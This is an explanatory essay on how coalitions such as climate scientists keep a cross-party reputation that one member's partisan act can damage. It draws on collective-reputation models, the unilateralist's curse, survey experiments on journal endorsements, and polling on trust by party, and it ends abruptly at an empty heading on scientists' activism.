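# How a coalition keeps a nonpartisan reputation that any one member can damage

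## What a shared reputation is and how one member can damage it

A nonpartisan reputation is the belief, among supporters of opposing parties, that a person or organisation speaks on its subject without trying to help either side win elections. Climate scientists, public health bodies, economists and groups that work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence depend on this reputation because they hope to influence laws and budgets, which pass through legislatures whose majorities change. They also share it with their colleagues, so a voter who has never heard of a particular climatologist judges that person by their opinion of climate scientists in general.

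A coalition is a set of people and organisations that outsiders group together because they share a cause, whether or not they have signed an agreement. The scientists who study global warming form one, though they work for hundreds of universities and most have never met. A coalition has cross-party credibility when supporters and officeholders of opposing parties believe what it says about its subject. Hurricane forecasters have it when a Republican governor and a Democratic governor both order evacuations based on the same forecast.

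A partisan act is a public act that helps or opposes a party or candidate, such as a medical journal's endorsement of a presidential candidate, a campaign donation or an attack advertisement. Policy advocacy is arguing for a measure without supporting or opposing a party or candidate. An example is a physician who asks a state legislature to raise the tobacco tax and would ask the same whichever party controlled it.

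A group's collective reputation is what outsiders believe about it based on how its members behave. Outsiders apply that belief to each member, so part of the damage from one member's act falls on the others. Economists call that part the spillover.

### Tirole's model of collective reputation

The economist Jean Tirole built the first formal model of the process. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole 1993; final version 1996) applies it to corrupt officials and to firms whose workers may skimp on quality.

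A shared reputation depends on outsiders knowing something, but not everything, about each member's record. They judge a member by combining the little they know of that person with what they know of the group, so the group's past affects even members who had no part in it. Outsiders who knew each member's full record would have no use for the group's, and no member would gain anything by behaving well if outsiders knew nothing about individual records.

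In the model an outsider meets a member of the group and either trusts him with a valuable task or gives him a lesser one, where cheating does less harm. Some members never cheat, some always do, and the rest, the "opportunists", cheat when it pays. Cheating brings an immediate gain G but leaves a mark on the member's record, which each later outsider discovers with probability x. In the simplest version, and as long as outsiders reward a clean record, an opportunist stays honest if

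G < δ · x · (B − b)

where B is the member's benefit from the valuable task, b the benefit from the lesser one, and δ a number below 1 for how much the next period counts against this one.

Opportunists have a reason to behave only while outsiders reward a clean record, and that reward can disappear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 members out of 100 never cheat, 10 always cheat and 50 are opportunists, and that half of the members who cheat go undetected. While the opportunists behave, 90 honest members and 5 undetected cheaters have clean records, so an outsider can be 95% confident that a member with a clean record is honest. If the opportunists start to cheat, 40 honest members and 30 undetected cheaters have clean records, and the outsider's confidence falls to 57%. An outsider who needs 80% confidence before handing over a valuable task will trust everyone with a clean record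 in the first case and nobody in the second. Once outsiders trust nobody, a clean record earns nothing and the opportunists have no reason to stop cheating. The same group can therefore settle into either state and stay there.

Tirole then asked what happens when a single bad period hits a group in the good state. Everyone alive at the time cheats once, because the temptation is briefly very large. With cheating on their records, the opportunists among them have less to lose and keep cheating. Newcomers have not cheated, but outsiders cannot tell them from old cheats who were never caught, so they suspect both. If the suspicion lasts long enough, newcomers gain too little from honesty and cheat as well, which extends the suspicion to the next cohort. The group's bad reputation then lasts even after all the original cheats are gone. A one-period clean-up is too short to restore trust.

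When Tirole's model is applied to a coalition, cheating corresponds to a partisan act, and the valuable task corresponds to a fair hearing from legislators of the other party. The fit is imperfect in two ways. Cheats in the model hide what they do, whereas an endorsement is meant to be seen, though outsiders cannot see how many of the endorser's colleagues would have done the same. Outsiders in the model also all dislike cheating, while a partisan act pleases one party's supporters and offends the other's. The model explains why blame spreads and why it lasts, but it gives no estimate of how much blame there will be.

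### The reputation commons

Researchers who study industries drew a similar idea from work on commons such as fisheries and pastures, which many people use and no one of them controls. The usual worry about a commons is that each user will take a little too much. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, a study of the American chemical industry, used the term "reputation commons" for the case where one firm's conduct changes how observers judge the rest. A single bad accident can damage an industry's reputation, whereas emptying a fishery takes many boats. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the founding chairman of the operators' new safety institute concluded that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

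One firm's accident or scandal can lower other firms' stock prices and sales. Barnett and King estimate that an ordinary chemical accident lowered the stock prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3% before the 1984 Bhopal gas disaster and 1.1% in the years after it. In *Firms and Collective Reputation* (2023), Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues found that the Volkswagen emissions scandal cut the annual sales of the other German carmakers by 34.6%.

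When one firm has an accident, observers may also blame others in its industry. Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, point out that firms in one industry do resemble each other, so an accident at one is some evidence about the others. Finding out how they differ takes more effort than most outsiders will make. Extreme events also weigh too heavily in people's impressions of a group, because they are the easiest to recall. Barnett and King add that treating all firms alike is simpler to administer. For example, when the US government could not determine which firms had filled the toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers for the clean-up.

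Good conduct gives only limited protection. Yue and Ingram cite research in which activists preferred to target more responsible companies because those companies were more likely to give in. A scrupulous coalition member may be vulnerable in the same way, since it has the most credibility to lose and the most reason to answer a reporter's call.

### When a shared name improves conduct

*Collective Quality* (Fleckinger, Mimra and Zago, 2024) shows that a shared reputation can make members either careless or more careful, depending on whether good or bad conduct comes to light. Let e be the chance that a member's conduct comes to light and μ the group's reputation, from 0 to 1. When only good conduct comes to light, as with prizes and wine ratings, a member makes an effort if its cost is below e(1 − μ), so a poor group reputation motivates the more able members to prove themselves. When only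 bad conduct comes to light, the limit is eμ, so a poor reputation discourages everyone. If e is 0.5 and the group's reputation falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the highest cost that members will bear rises from 0.05 to 0.30 in the first case and falls from 0.45 to 0.20 in the second.

Partisan acts belong mostly to the second setting, which is also the one Tirole models. Newspapers report one member's endorsement but not that forty colleagues declined to make one. The setting can change, though. In a worked example, Fleckinger and colleagues find that even a small chance of good conduct coming to light eliminates the equilibrium in which nobody makes the effort to behave well. This gives a coalition a reason to make its work with both parties visible.

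In other models, the effect of a shared reputation depends on how much outsiders already trust the group. *The benefit of collective reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2019) compares two firms under one brand with two firms under separate brands. Sharing a brand tempts each firm to rely on the other's effort in the long run, but it also weakens the short-run temptation to exploit a very good reputation, because a shared reputation never gets quite that good. According to a 2016 draft by Neeman and colleagues, when failures reveal a bad firm, a shared brand strengthens incentives only if the group's reputation starts low and the firms do not care too much about the future. A partisan act is this kind of failure, so a coalition that is already widely trusted should expect little help from this effect.

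*Collective brands* (Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2018) identifies a different benefit of a shared name. The name gives outsiders more past conduct to judge by, which gives members more reason to behave well. This result applies to members of the same type, so it does not cover coalitions that mix cautious research institutes with campaigners.

### When each member decides alone

A member can damage a shared reputation without bad motives. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several people who want only the common good, any one of whom can take a step that affects everybody. Each estimates the step's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the step is actually harmful, whether someone takes it depends on the most favourable estimate, not the average one. The more people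 there are, the further that estimate is likely to exceed the true value.

The same thing happens when one member can spoil what the others are trying to keep up. Bostrom and colleagues use an example from Norse myth, in which the goddess Hel agreed to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused. A nonpartisan reputation is similar because it depends on every member abstaining from partisan activity.

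If each of n members has a chance p of acting, each holds back with probability 1 − p, all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a coalition, let p be each member's chance of committing a damaging partisan act in a given year.

| Members | Chance of at least one act if p = 1% | Chance of at least one act if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
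| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |

The risk grows with time as it does with membership, so ten members over five years run the same 92% risk as fifty members in one year. For a coalition of fifty to keep its yearly risk below 10%, each member's yearly chance of a lapse would have to be about 0.2%, or roughly one lapse in 475 years. Asking everyone to be a little more careful will not reduce the chance that far.

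The formula assumes that members act independently and have equal chances, and neither assumption holds in politics. Elections tempt all members at once, so their partisan acts cluster in certain years. This lowers the average yearly risk but raises it in election years, when it matters most. If p is 9% in election years and 1% in the years between, ten members face an average yearly risk of 35% instead of the formula's 40%, but a risk of 61% in election years. Unequal chances raise the average risk. If nine members would never endorse anyone and one endorses every other year, the average chance per member is still 5%, but the coalition's yearly risk is 50%. All of that risk comes from one member, so a general appeal for restraint would miss the problem.

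The curse also depends on people acting on their first impressions. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers more careful people, who reason that their own decision matters only if nobody else has acted, in which case the others probably think the step is a bad idea. With fifteen people whose impressions are right 75% of the time, someone who favours the step should take it only about 15% of the time. A majority vote reduces mistakes much faster. The model assumes that a second act adds nothing to the first, which is not true of endorsements, but a member who finds that no colleague has endorsed anyone still has some evidence that endorsing is a bad idea.

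Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but doubts that it matters everywhere, because societies have built treaties, regulators and drug trials that guard against over-optimistic actors. The curse matters most where no such protection exists. By that reasoning, a profession with a governing body is safer than a loose set of advocacy groups.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in these situations should make themselves less likely to act alone, whether by sharing information first, discounting their own estimates or deferring to the group. They acknowledge the objection that Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have kept quiet under such a rule. They reply that people may remember dissidents who turned out to be right better than those who did harm, and that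 a bias towards acting alone can exist even if people in the past were too deferential. This does not fully answer the objection. A member who sincerely believes that one party's victory would be a disaster for the cause will see restraint as the greater risk, and the principle provides no way to tell whether that member is wrong.

### How one member's act reaches the others

The simplest way one member can damage the coalition's reputation is through the label its members share, and the industry studies are directly relevant to this. Someone who reads that a scientific journal has endorsed a candidate may remember only that scientists did.

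Shared funders tie members together even when their names don't. Suppose a foundation pays for a research institute's reports while its founder gives to a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. A legislator who learns of both has reason to wonder what the reports are for, even if the researchers wrote them in good faith. Shared staff have a similar effect. An analyst who leaves a nonpartisan institute to advise a campaign and returns after the election gives outsiders a reason to see the institute as a place where campaign staff work between elections.

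Public donation records can damage a nonpartisan reputation even when no one makes a political gesture. The US Federal Election Commission publishes the names and employers of people who give a federal candidate more than $200. Anyone can sort the list by employer and may find that the staff of an organisation that has never endorsed a candidate gave almost entirely to one party.

Most of these links would go unnoticed if opponents had no motive to look for them. A trade association that wants to defeat a bill gains by showing that one of the bill's supporters also paid for attack advertisements, and it will pick the supporter whose conduct looks worst. So the n in the formula is larger than any membership list, because it includes everyone an opponent can plausibly connect with the cause, even people who never agreed to hold back.

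## Estimate what one partisan act costs its author and the rest of the group

Survey experiments give the clearest estimates of how much a partisan act reduces trust. Researchers tell a random half of participants about the act and the other half about something neutral, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the halves are chosen at random, a clear gap between their answers must come from learning of the act. Researchers often report the gap in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a drop of one standard deviation moves a person from the middle of the group to about the bottom sixth.

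### Endorsing a candidate

In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president in an editorial that condemned Donald Trump's response to the COVID-19 pandemic. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how learning of the endorsement affected 4,260 American adults in the summer of 2021. Half read a short summary of the editorial with a screenshot, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design in the same format. Both groups also read that *Nature* is one of the most cited and most prestigious journals in the world. About 55% of the participants preferred Biden and 35% preferred Trump. Zhang excluded the 9% who preferred someone else from the analysis.

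Reading about the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and their trust in its impartiality by 0.63, both large effects. Trump supporters who had not read about it already trusted the journal less than Biden supporters did, and the news made that gap 3.5 times as wide on knowledge and twice as wide on impartiality. Biden supporters' trust in the journal's knowledge rose by only 0.11 standard deviations, and their trust in its impartiality rose by too little to distinguish from chance.

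People sometimes express hostility in surveys that they would not act on, so Zhang also offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants, at a time when Delta was spreading. They could ask for articles from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic, news websites or any combination of these. Among Trump supporters, 37.1% of those who had read about the design asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 22.9% of those who had read about the endorsement, a difference of 14.2 percentage points.

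The endorsement did almost nothing for Biden. Zhang asked which candidate would have handled the pandemic better and which made better use of scientific knowledge, the points on which the editorial based its case. Neither candidate's supporters clearly changed their answers, and the data rule out any shift larger than about 0.12 standard deviations.

Participants read a quotation, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Trump supporters who knew of the endorsement were about as likely to accept this as those who did not. The endorsement damaged *Nature*'s credibility as a source, but it did not reduce acceptance of the one scientific claim that Zhang tested.

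How much trust people lost depended on what they had expected. Before showing participants a message, Zhang asked how likely it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate in 2020. Trump supporters who thought it not at all likely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure that it had. This suggests that participants were learning something about the journal, because a mere reminder of a grievance should have affected both groups about equally. An organisation with a long record of neutrality will therefore probably lose more trust from its first endorsement than a habitual endorser will from its next one.

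Later experiments found effects in the same direction for other journals and another election. *Presidential candidate endorsements by scientific journals decrease trust in science* (Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 6,281 participants in all, on what journals wrote about the candidates in 2020 and 2024. The fullest account of the design is in *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, an essay by Pielke, a long-standing critic of partisanship in science. Participants read a neutral description of a journal, either alone or with excerpts from its election statement. Those who saw the excerpts trusted science less as an institution and were more inclined to think that scientists' personal values shape their findings.

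Trust fell mainly among conservatives and moderates and hardly changed among liberals. The loss among moderates matters to any group that hopes whichever party wins will listen to it, but Zhang's comparison of Trump and Biden supporters could not show that loss. The losses were modest, though. In The Conversation in 2020, the team called the effects in its first two experiments small but statistically significant.

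It is less settled why endorsements do this. In *The Nature endorsement and the value-free ideal*, the philosopher of science Dan Hicks (2023) suggests that Biden and Trump voters read the same editorial differently. Biden voters saw scientists trying to protect public health, while many Trump voters saw scientists shifting the blame for the pandemic and asking for more power over people's lives. Hicks disputes the more obvious explanation, that people expect scientists to stay neutral and punish them when they do not, because Biden voters would then have marked *Nature* down as well, and they did not.

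Zhang did not test an endorsement of a Republican, so the experiment cannot show whether participants disliked *Nature* taking sides or disliked the side it took. Either way, *Nature* lost trust within the party it opposed. But if Hicks is right, a critical editorial that endorsed nobody might have reduced trust nearly as much. Zhang lists that comparison as a question for future study.

### Political posts by individual scientists

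In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025) tested expressions of support for either party. They first measured how common such expressions are in the Twitter posts of about 98,000 US academics from 2016 to 2022. Of these academics, 44% had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate action, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7% of other American users.

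They then asked a representative sample of 1,700 Americans to rate fictional scientists. According to the published instructions, each participant saw five profiles that varied in the scientist's gender, field, seniority, university, Twitter biography and sample post, which was based on real tweets. Participants rated each scientist's credibility from 0 to 10, and how willing they were to read the scientist's opinions. To encourage honest answers, the researchers promised to send each participant the views of a scientist who resembled their highest-rated profile.

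| Scientist's apparent politics | Credibility, compared with a neutral scientist | Willingness to read the scientist's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | −39% | −42% |
| Moderately Republican | −9% | −8% |
| Moderately Democratic | −7% | −4.5% |
| Strongly Democratic | −11% | −10.7% |

A second sample of 2,000 Americans gave the same main results. In a later version of the paper, with 4,000 US respondents, Alabrese and colleagues again report that neutral scientists are the most credible and that stronger posts reduce a scientist's credibility more.

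Strongly Republican scientists lost more than three times as much credibility as strongly Democratic ones, partly because they lost it with both parties. Democratic respondents rated neutral and Democratic scientists about equally and rated Republican ones lower. Republican respondents trusted moderately Republican scientists most, the most conservative ones somewhat less, and Democratic ones less again. A group whose members and friends are mostly Democrats will therefore hear few complaints about pro-Democratic posts from the people it knows, and may conclude that they do no harm.

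Journalists' reactions were more lopsided. Alabrese and colleagues showed 135 journalists from several countries profiles of economists whose biographies marked them as strongly Republican, strongly Democratic or neutral. The journalists rated the Republicans 33% less credible than the neutral economists and were 40% less likely to want their opinion pieces in a newsletter. The figures for the Democrats were 5% and 2%, neither distinguishable from zero. The researchers attributed this gap to the large number of liberals among the journalists, since the conservative ones were about as biased in the other direction. The sample is small, but the finding suggests a harm that surveys of the public miss. When reporters stop calling a scientist, the scientist loses readers who never saw the original post.

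Scientists already know that posting about politics lowers the public's trust in them. The researchers told 128 scientists that the public's trust in scientists who keep politics off social media was 7.2 out of 10, and offered a small bonus for guessing the figure for those who post about politics. The scientists guessed a larger drop in trust than the experiment had found. They also broadly agreed that colleagues should avoid giving political opinions outside their expertise. Ignorance of this effect is therefore unlikely to explain why so many academics post anyway. A more likely reason is that the person who posts gets all the attention but bears only part of the damage.

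### Arguing for a policy

Policy advocacy damages credibility much less, at least with the general public. For *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, Kotcher and colleagues (2017) invented a meteorologist named Dave Wilson. More than 1,200 Americans each read one of six Facebook posts by Wilson and rated his credibility. In the mildest post, Wilson only reported that carbon dioxide levels were rising, according to E Magazine's *Why Scientists Should Speak Out*. In others he called for action on climate change without naming a measure, asked for emissions limits on coal-fired power plants, or argued for more nuclear power.

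Only the nuclear post hurt Wilson's credibility, and Eos, a science news magazine, reported that the loss was slight. Participants' ratings of the scientific community as a whole barely moved. The researchers wrote in The Conversation that Wilson was as credible when he argued for cutting emissions from coal plants as when he described new evidence. Participants therefore seem to have reacted to the particular policy rather than to advocacy itself. A general rule about advocacy won't tell scientists how much a recommendation would hurt their credibility, so they have to consider how the public feels about that recommendation.

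Openly stating one's values may also do little damage to trust. Hicks and the psychologist Emilio Lobato repeated an earlier experiment in which a fictional scientist, Riley Spence, gave a conclusion about the safety of bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics. In some versions, Spence first declared that protecting public health, or promoting economic growth, should be a top national priority. In the earlier study, with just under 500 people, this declaration lowered trust in Spence by about half a point on a seven-point scale. With almost 1,000 people, Hicks and Lobato estimated the drop at between 0 and 0.3 points. Participants trusted Spence more when the stated priority was public health than when it was economic growth, even if they themselves preferred growth.

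A scientist may lose some trust merely by publicising a result that one side dislikes, and a sign of allegiance adds to the loss. In a further task, Alabrese and colleagues showed participants an economist who had posted a research finding on a politically charged subject. The post given in the instructions reported that restrictive migration policies are associated with worse health among migrants. Republicans found this economist less credible than one who had posted about game theory, even when nothing in the biography suggested a party. Their ratings fell further when the biography called the economist an "Advocate for Equality".

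The other finding rests on one man's recollection, more than twenty years after the events, but it concerns officials, and none of the experiments included them. In 2006 Pielke interviewed Frank Press, who had led the US National Academy of Sciences in the early 1980s, and asked why the Academy never studied President Reagan's proposed missile defence system. Press replied that roughly 60% of the Academy's members had signed a petition against the system. He believed that politicians would have dismissed even a balanced committee's report because they would have thought the Academy had already made up its mind. The petition opposed a programme and endorsed no candidate, and the signatories acted as individuals, yet in Press's judgement it left the whole Academy unable to advise credibly on that question. Advocacy that hardly bothers the public may still lead officials to dismiss a group's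 advice.

### Marching

The March for Science fell between arguing for a policy and backing a party. More than 100 scientific organisations supported its rallies, held in Washington and hundreds of other places in April 2017, early in Trump's first term. The organisers called the march political but not partisan. Pielke cites a survey at three of the rallies in which 110 participating scientists gave their party, and only one was a Republican.

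Motta (2018), in *The Polarizing Effect of the March for Science on Attitudes toward Scientists*, surveyed the same people three days before the march and two days after it. Liberals' views of scientists improved and conservatives' views worsened, but views of scientific research hardly changed in that time. Zhang later found that people thought less of scientists while their belief in climate change, at first, hardly changed.

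Motta's study is weaker evidence than the experiments. Anyone in the United States could have seen the coverage, so the study had no comparison group that had certainly missed it, and other events that week could also have moved opinion. Its advantage is that it followed a real event that reached people through ordinary news. The public also saw some point in the marches. In a poll by the Pew Research Center (2017), 59% of Americans expected that spring's science marches to encourage scientists to be more active in public affairs, though Democrats expected more of the marches than Republicans did.

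### The share that falls on everyone else

Zhang also asked participants how much they trusted "US scientists" in general, using the same wording as for *Nature*. Among Trump supporters, news of the endorsement also lowered trust in scientists' knowledge by 0.130 standard deviations and in their impartiality by 0.161. Dividing these figures by the journal's own losses gives a rough measure of the spillover.

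| Measure of trust | *Nature*'s loss | US scientists' loss | Spillover | Other members whose losses together exceed *Nature*'s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.854 | 0.130 | 15% | 7 |
| Impartiality | 0.633 | 0.161 | 25% | 4 |

The last column assumes that each other member of the group loses as much trust as "US scientists" did. In general, if the author of the act loses L, the group has n members and the spillover is s, the whole group loses

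L × [1 + (n − 1) × s]

For a coalition of fifty, that comes to about 8 times the author's own loss on knowledge and 13 times on impartiality. A member who weighs an endorsement against only its own loss therefore counts roughly a tenth of the harm. This adds to the problem Bostrom and colleagues described, in which the most optimistic member acts for everyone. That member may overestimate the benefit and also see only a fraction of the harm.

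These figures are rough, partly because the spillover estimates are imprecise. Statistical uncertainty in the scientists' losses alone means that the number of other members in the last column could be anywhere from 4 to 33 for knowledge and from 3 to 11 for impartiality. Adding up losses also treats every member's credibility as equally valuable, but a coalition may rely on two or three members for most of its access to legislators.

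The other difficulty is that "US scientists" are not a coalition. Zhang warns that *Nature* is so famous that people may take it to stand for science as a whole, and that a lesser-known journal might do less damage to others. A member with a good record of its own may also suffer less harm than the group does, because outsiders have something else to judge it by. But scientists number in the millions, and most have no connection with *Nature*. In a coalition of twenty organisations that share funders and sign the same letters, one member's endorsement could easily do the others more than 15% or 25% of the damage it does to the endorser. Zhang's data can't show which of these effects is larger.

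Hicks considers the effect on scientists in general negligible. Hicks reads the figures as points on a five-point scale, whereas Zhang reports them in standard deviations, but they are small either way. A single scientist would hardly notice such a loss. For a coalition that depends on the other party's attention, though, the total loss also matters, and every member suffers the same small loss at once.

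The spillover also depends on the kind of act. Kotcher and colleagues found almost none from policy advocacy, even when Wilson asked for limits on coal plants. So a coalition has much less reason to worry about members who argue for bills than about members who back candidates.

### From the laboratory to an election

Everyone in Zhang's treatment group read about the endorsement, but most voters never hear of a journal's editorial. A referee made this point in the paper's published reviews (Nature Human Behaviour, *Peer Review Information*), noting that the experiment showed that such harm can happen, not that it had happened in 2020. Zhang accepted the criticism and toned down the conclusion. The real loss depends on how many people learn of the act. If one in ten Trump supporters had heard of the endorsement and reacted as the participants did, Trump supporters' average trust in *Nature*'s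 knowledge would have fallen by less than 0.09 standard deviations instead of 0.85.

But that share can change. Conservative news outlets reported the journals' endorsements widely, and an opponent who wants to discredit a report can remind its readers of the endorsement when the report matters. Zhang's 0.85 is then a fair guide to the loss among the people reminded.

How long the damage lasts is unknown. Participants answered within minutes of reading, and nobody questioned them again. Zhang's first draft suggested that the effects would probably last, but Zhang removed the claim after the same referee objected. Duration matters because lasting suspicion makes a collective reputation so hard to repair in Tirole's model, and a single-session experiment cannot show whether suspicion lasts. It also cannot show how repeated acts add up, or how much they have contributed to the long decline of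 conservatives' trust in scientists.

Almost all of this evidence comes from the United States, where two parties compete for nearly every office and people often dislike the other side intensely. Zhang expects similar effects in other Western democracies because education increasingly divides voters there too, but the experiment did not test this.

### *Nature*'s case for endorsing

*Nature* responded to Zhang's findings in March 2023. Its editors argued that speaking up becomes important when candidates have a record of causing harm, dismiss facts and threaten scholarly autonomy (The Washington Times, 2023). They said that they used their voice "sparingly" and with evidence, that they would do so again when the occasion demanded it, and that inaction also does harm. Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of the rival journal *Science*, publicly agreed, and according to Pielke, *Nature* endorsed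 Kamala Harris in 2024.

Zhang replied that, according to the data, the argument about inaction was wrong because the endorsement had changed no minds about the candidates. This is a strong answer if the purpose was to win votes, but it is incomplete. Participants answered about nine months after the election, when most had long since made up their minds about both men. A shift too small for the experiment to detect could still matter in a close race, and Zhang did not measure whether the endorsement made anyone more likely to vote. The editors may also have had aims other than persuasion, such as supporting researchers whose work was under political attack.

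The harm from staying silent is harder to estimate from these experiments. Zhang's control group read about a redesign, and nobody read that *Nature* had considered endorsing a candidate and declined, so the results don't show whether Biden supporters or scientists would have thought less of a journal that kept quiet. Alabrese and colleagues found that many scientists had held back political views for fear of the consequences, and noted that the public may lose useful information as a result. They estimated the penalty for speaking but left a full comparison of its harms and benefits to later research.

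This evidence doesn't require scientists to stay out of public argument, as Zhang says. In a summary for other researchers, Zhang called the journals' endorsements sincere reactions to troubling developments, and pointed to the work on climate advocacy as evidence that scientists can take part in polarised debates without losing credibility. Hyde is more critical of the editors. In *Science Shouldn't Be Political*, Hyde accepts that politically involved science can still be objective, but argues that the loss of trust is too harmful to justify it except in rare cases. *Nature*'s editors also say that such occasions are rare. They disagree with Hyde about whether 2020 was one of them, and about who should make that decision when the loss of trust harms scientists who had no say.

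## Track trust by party and find what is lowering it: climate scientists

Zhang's experiment measured how much trust falls among people who learn of one endorsement. A coalition also needs to know whether its reputation is falling among either party's supporters, and whether partisan acts are the cause. Finding out requires surveys of both parties' supporters over many years and a way to tell one cause from another. Climate scientists are a useful American case because polls on global warming go back to the 1980s.

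### Ask the same question at intervals

Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans how much confidence they have in scientists "to act in the best interests of the public", from a great deal to none at all. Respondents rate other groups at the same time, in random order. Pew can compare 2026 with 2020 because it has barely changed the wording, though since 2024 it has also interviewed some people by phone with slightly modified questions.

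A coalition that copies this method should track each party's level of trust as well as the gap between the parties. If Democrats' trust fell from 90% to 78% and Republicans' from 65% to 60%, the gap would narrow from 25 points to 18 even though both parties trusted the coalition less.

Chance alone makes two surveys differ. If n people answer and a share p of them trust the group, the typical size of the chance error, called the standard error, is

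√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With 800 respondents per party and trust near 50%, the standard error of each party's estimate is 1.8 points. A change between two surveys includes the error of both, so its standard error is √2 times as large, or 2.5 points. Researchers conventionally treat a change as distinguishable from chance when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, so one party's trust must move by about 5 points. A change in the gap between parties depends on four estimates (two parties in two surveys), so it must be about 7 points.

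| Respondents per party in each survey | Smallest detectable change in one party's trust | Smallest detectable change in the party gap |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 6.9 points | 9.8 points |
| 800 | 4.9 points | 6.9 points |
| 1,600 | 3.5 points | 4.9 points |
| 3,200 | 2.4 points | 3.5 points |

Real surveys are less precise than this because pollsters weight the answers to match the population. Pew's sample of 5,111 adults had a margin of error of 1.7 points, whereas a random sample of that size would have had 1.4. Pew's survey was therefore about as precise as a random sample of 3,300. At the same rate, 800 interviews are about as precise as a random sample of 520, and the thresholds rise to about 6 points for one party and almost 9 for the gap between parties.

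A tracking survey will therefore almost never detect the effect of a single act. Zhang's spillover estimate for trust in scientists' knowledge, 0.13 standard deviations, is about 5 percentage points when trust is near 50%. If only one in ten Trump supporters had heard of the endorsement, average trust among all Trump supporters would have fallen by about half a point, and a survey would need about 77,000 respondents per party to detect that. A coalition that sees no change in the year after a member's endorsement has learned very little about how the endorsement affected trust.

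The trend in trust also depends on how much confidence counts as trust. *The surprising truth about trust in science* reports that the share of Americans with at least some confidence in the scientific community stayed above 80% from 1973 to 2024, while the share with a great deal of confidence dropped sharply in 2022. Either figure alone would mislead, so a coalition should decide which to report before the results arrive, and preferably report both. The article attributes the recent drop to a wider loss of trust in civic institutions, so the coalition's survey should also ask about a few unrelated institutions. If confidence in all of them falls equally, the coalition's own conduct is unlikely to be the cause.

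### Where trust stands in 2026

Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (2026) reports that 77% of adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, including 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans, counting people who lean towards each party. In late 2024, the party figures were 88% and 66%, according to IFLScience's *Americans Divided Over Belief That US Science Is Losing Ground*. The gap grew from 22 points to 25, a change too small to mean much, and Pew describes both parties' views as largely unchanged.

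The share of U.S. adults with confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in 2023, then rose to 76% in 2024, according to Pew surveys reported in Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024). Pew Research Center also finds that Republican confidence remains far below its early 2020 level and that the party gap has been about the same size in every survey since 2021. Most of the Republican loss of confidence in scientists in general therefore came early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which suggests that masks, vaccines and school closures contributed more than anything climate scientists did.

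Pollsters ask more often whether people accept climate scientists' main finding than whether they trust the scientists. The National Center for Science Education's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026) reports that 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans say the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity. That 54-point gap is about twice the partisan gap in confidence in scientists. The wording again makes a large difference. When the Muhlenberg College Institute of Public Opinion (2025) asked only whether there is solid evidence of rising temperatures, 94% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans said yes.

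Asking people what they believe about climate change is a poor way to measure their trust in climate scientists, though. Zhang's participants lost trust in *Nature* without becoming less likely to accept its statement about climate change, and the opposite could also happen. Researchers at Columbia University, whose international study found that trust in climate scientists divides along political lines, also warn against equating trust in the science with trust in the scientists. Their sample was mostly young and overrepresented educated women, so the study can't replace repeated surveys of Americans. A coalition that wants to know how people regard its own members should ask about them by name.

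### How climate became a party issue

The parties started out fairly close on climate change. In June 1988 James Hansen, a climatologist at NASA, told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president that year, promised to counter the greenhouse effect with the "White House effect". As president he signed the United Nations climate treaty of 1992, which the Senate approved within months.

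The parties divided over what to do about climate change. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any agreement that would cut rich countries' emissions without commitments from developing countries. That December Al Gore, the Democratic vice president, went to Kyoto and helped conclude such an agreement, which President Clinton never submitted to the Senate for approval. Gore, by then a former Democratic presidential candidate, became the best-known advocate of action on climate change through his film *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006). Some Republicans still favoured limits, among them John McCain, who campaigned in 2008 for a cap on emissions with tradable permits. In 2009 the House passed a bill to create such a cap with only eight Republican votes, and the Senate never voted on it.

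Later that year the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its "endangerment finding" that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, which gave it the legal basis for regulating vehicle emissions. Under Donald Trump, the EPA proposed to rescind the finding in July 2025 and did so in February 2026, according to the American Institute of Physics.

Over the same decades, Republican voters became much more sceptical of climate science. Four explanations are common: climate scientists became activists, Democratic politicians took up the cause and repelled Republicans, industry paid for a campaign to spread doubt about the science, or Republicans disliked the regulation that the findings seemed to require.

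### Scientists' own activism

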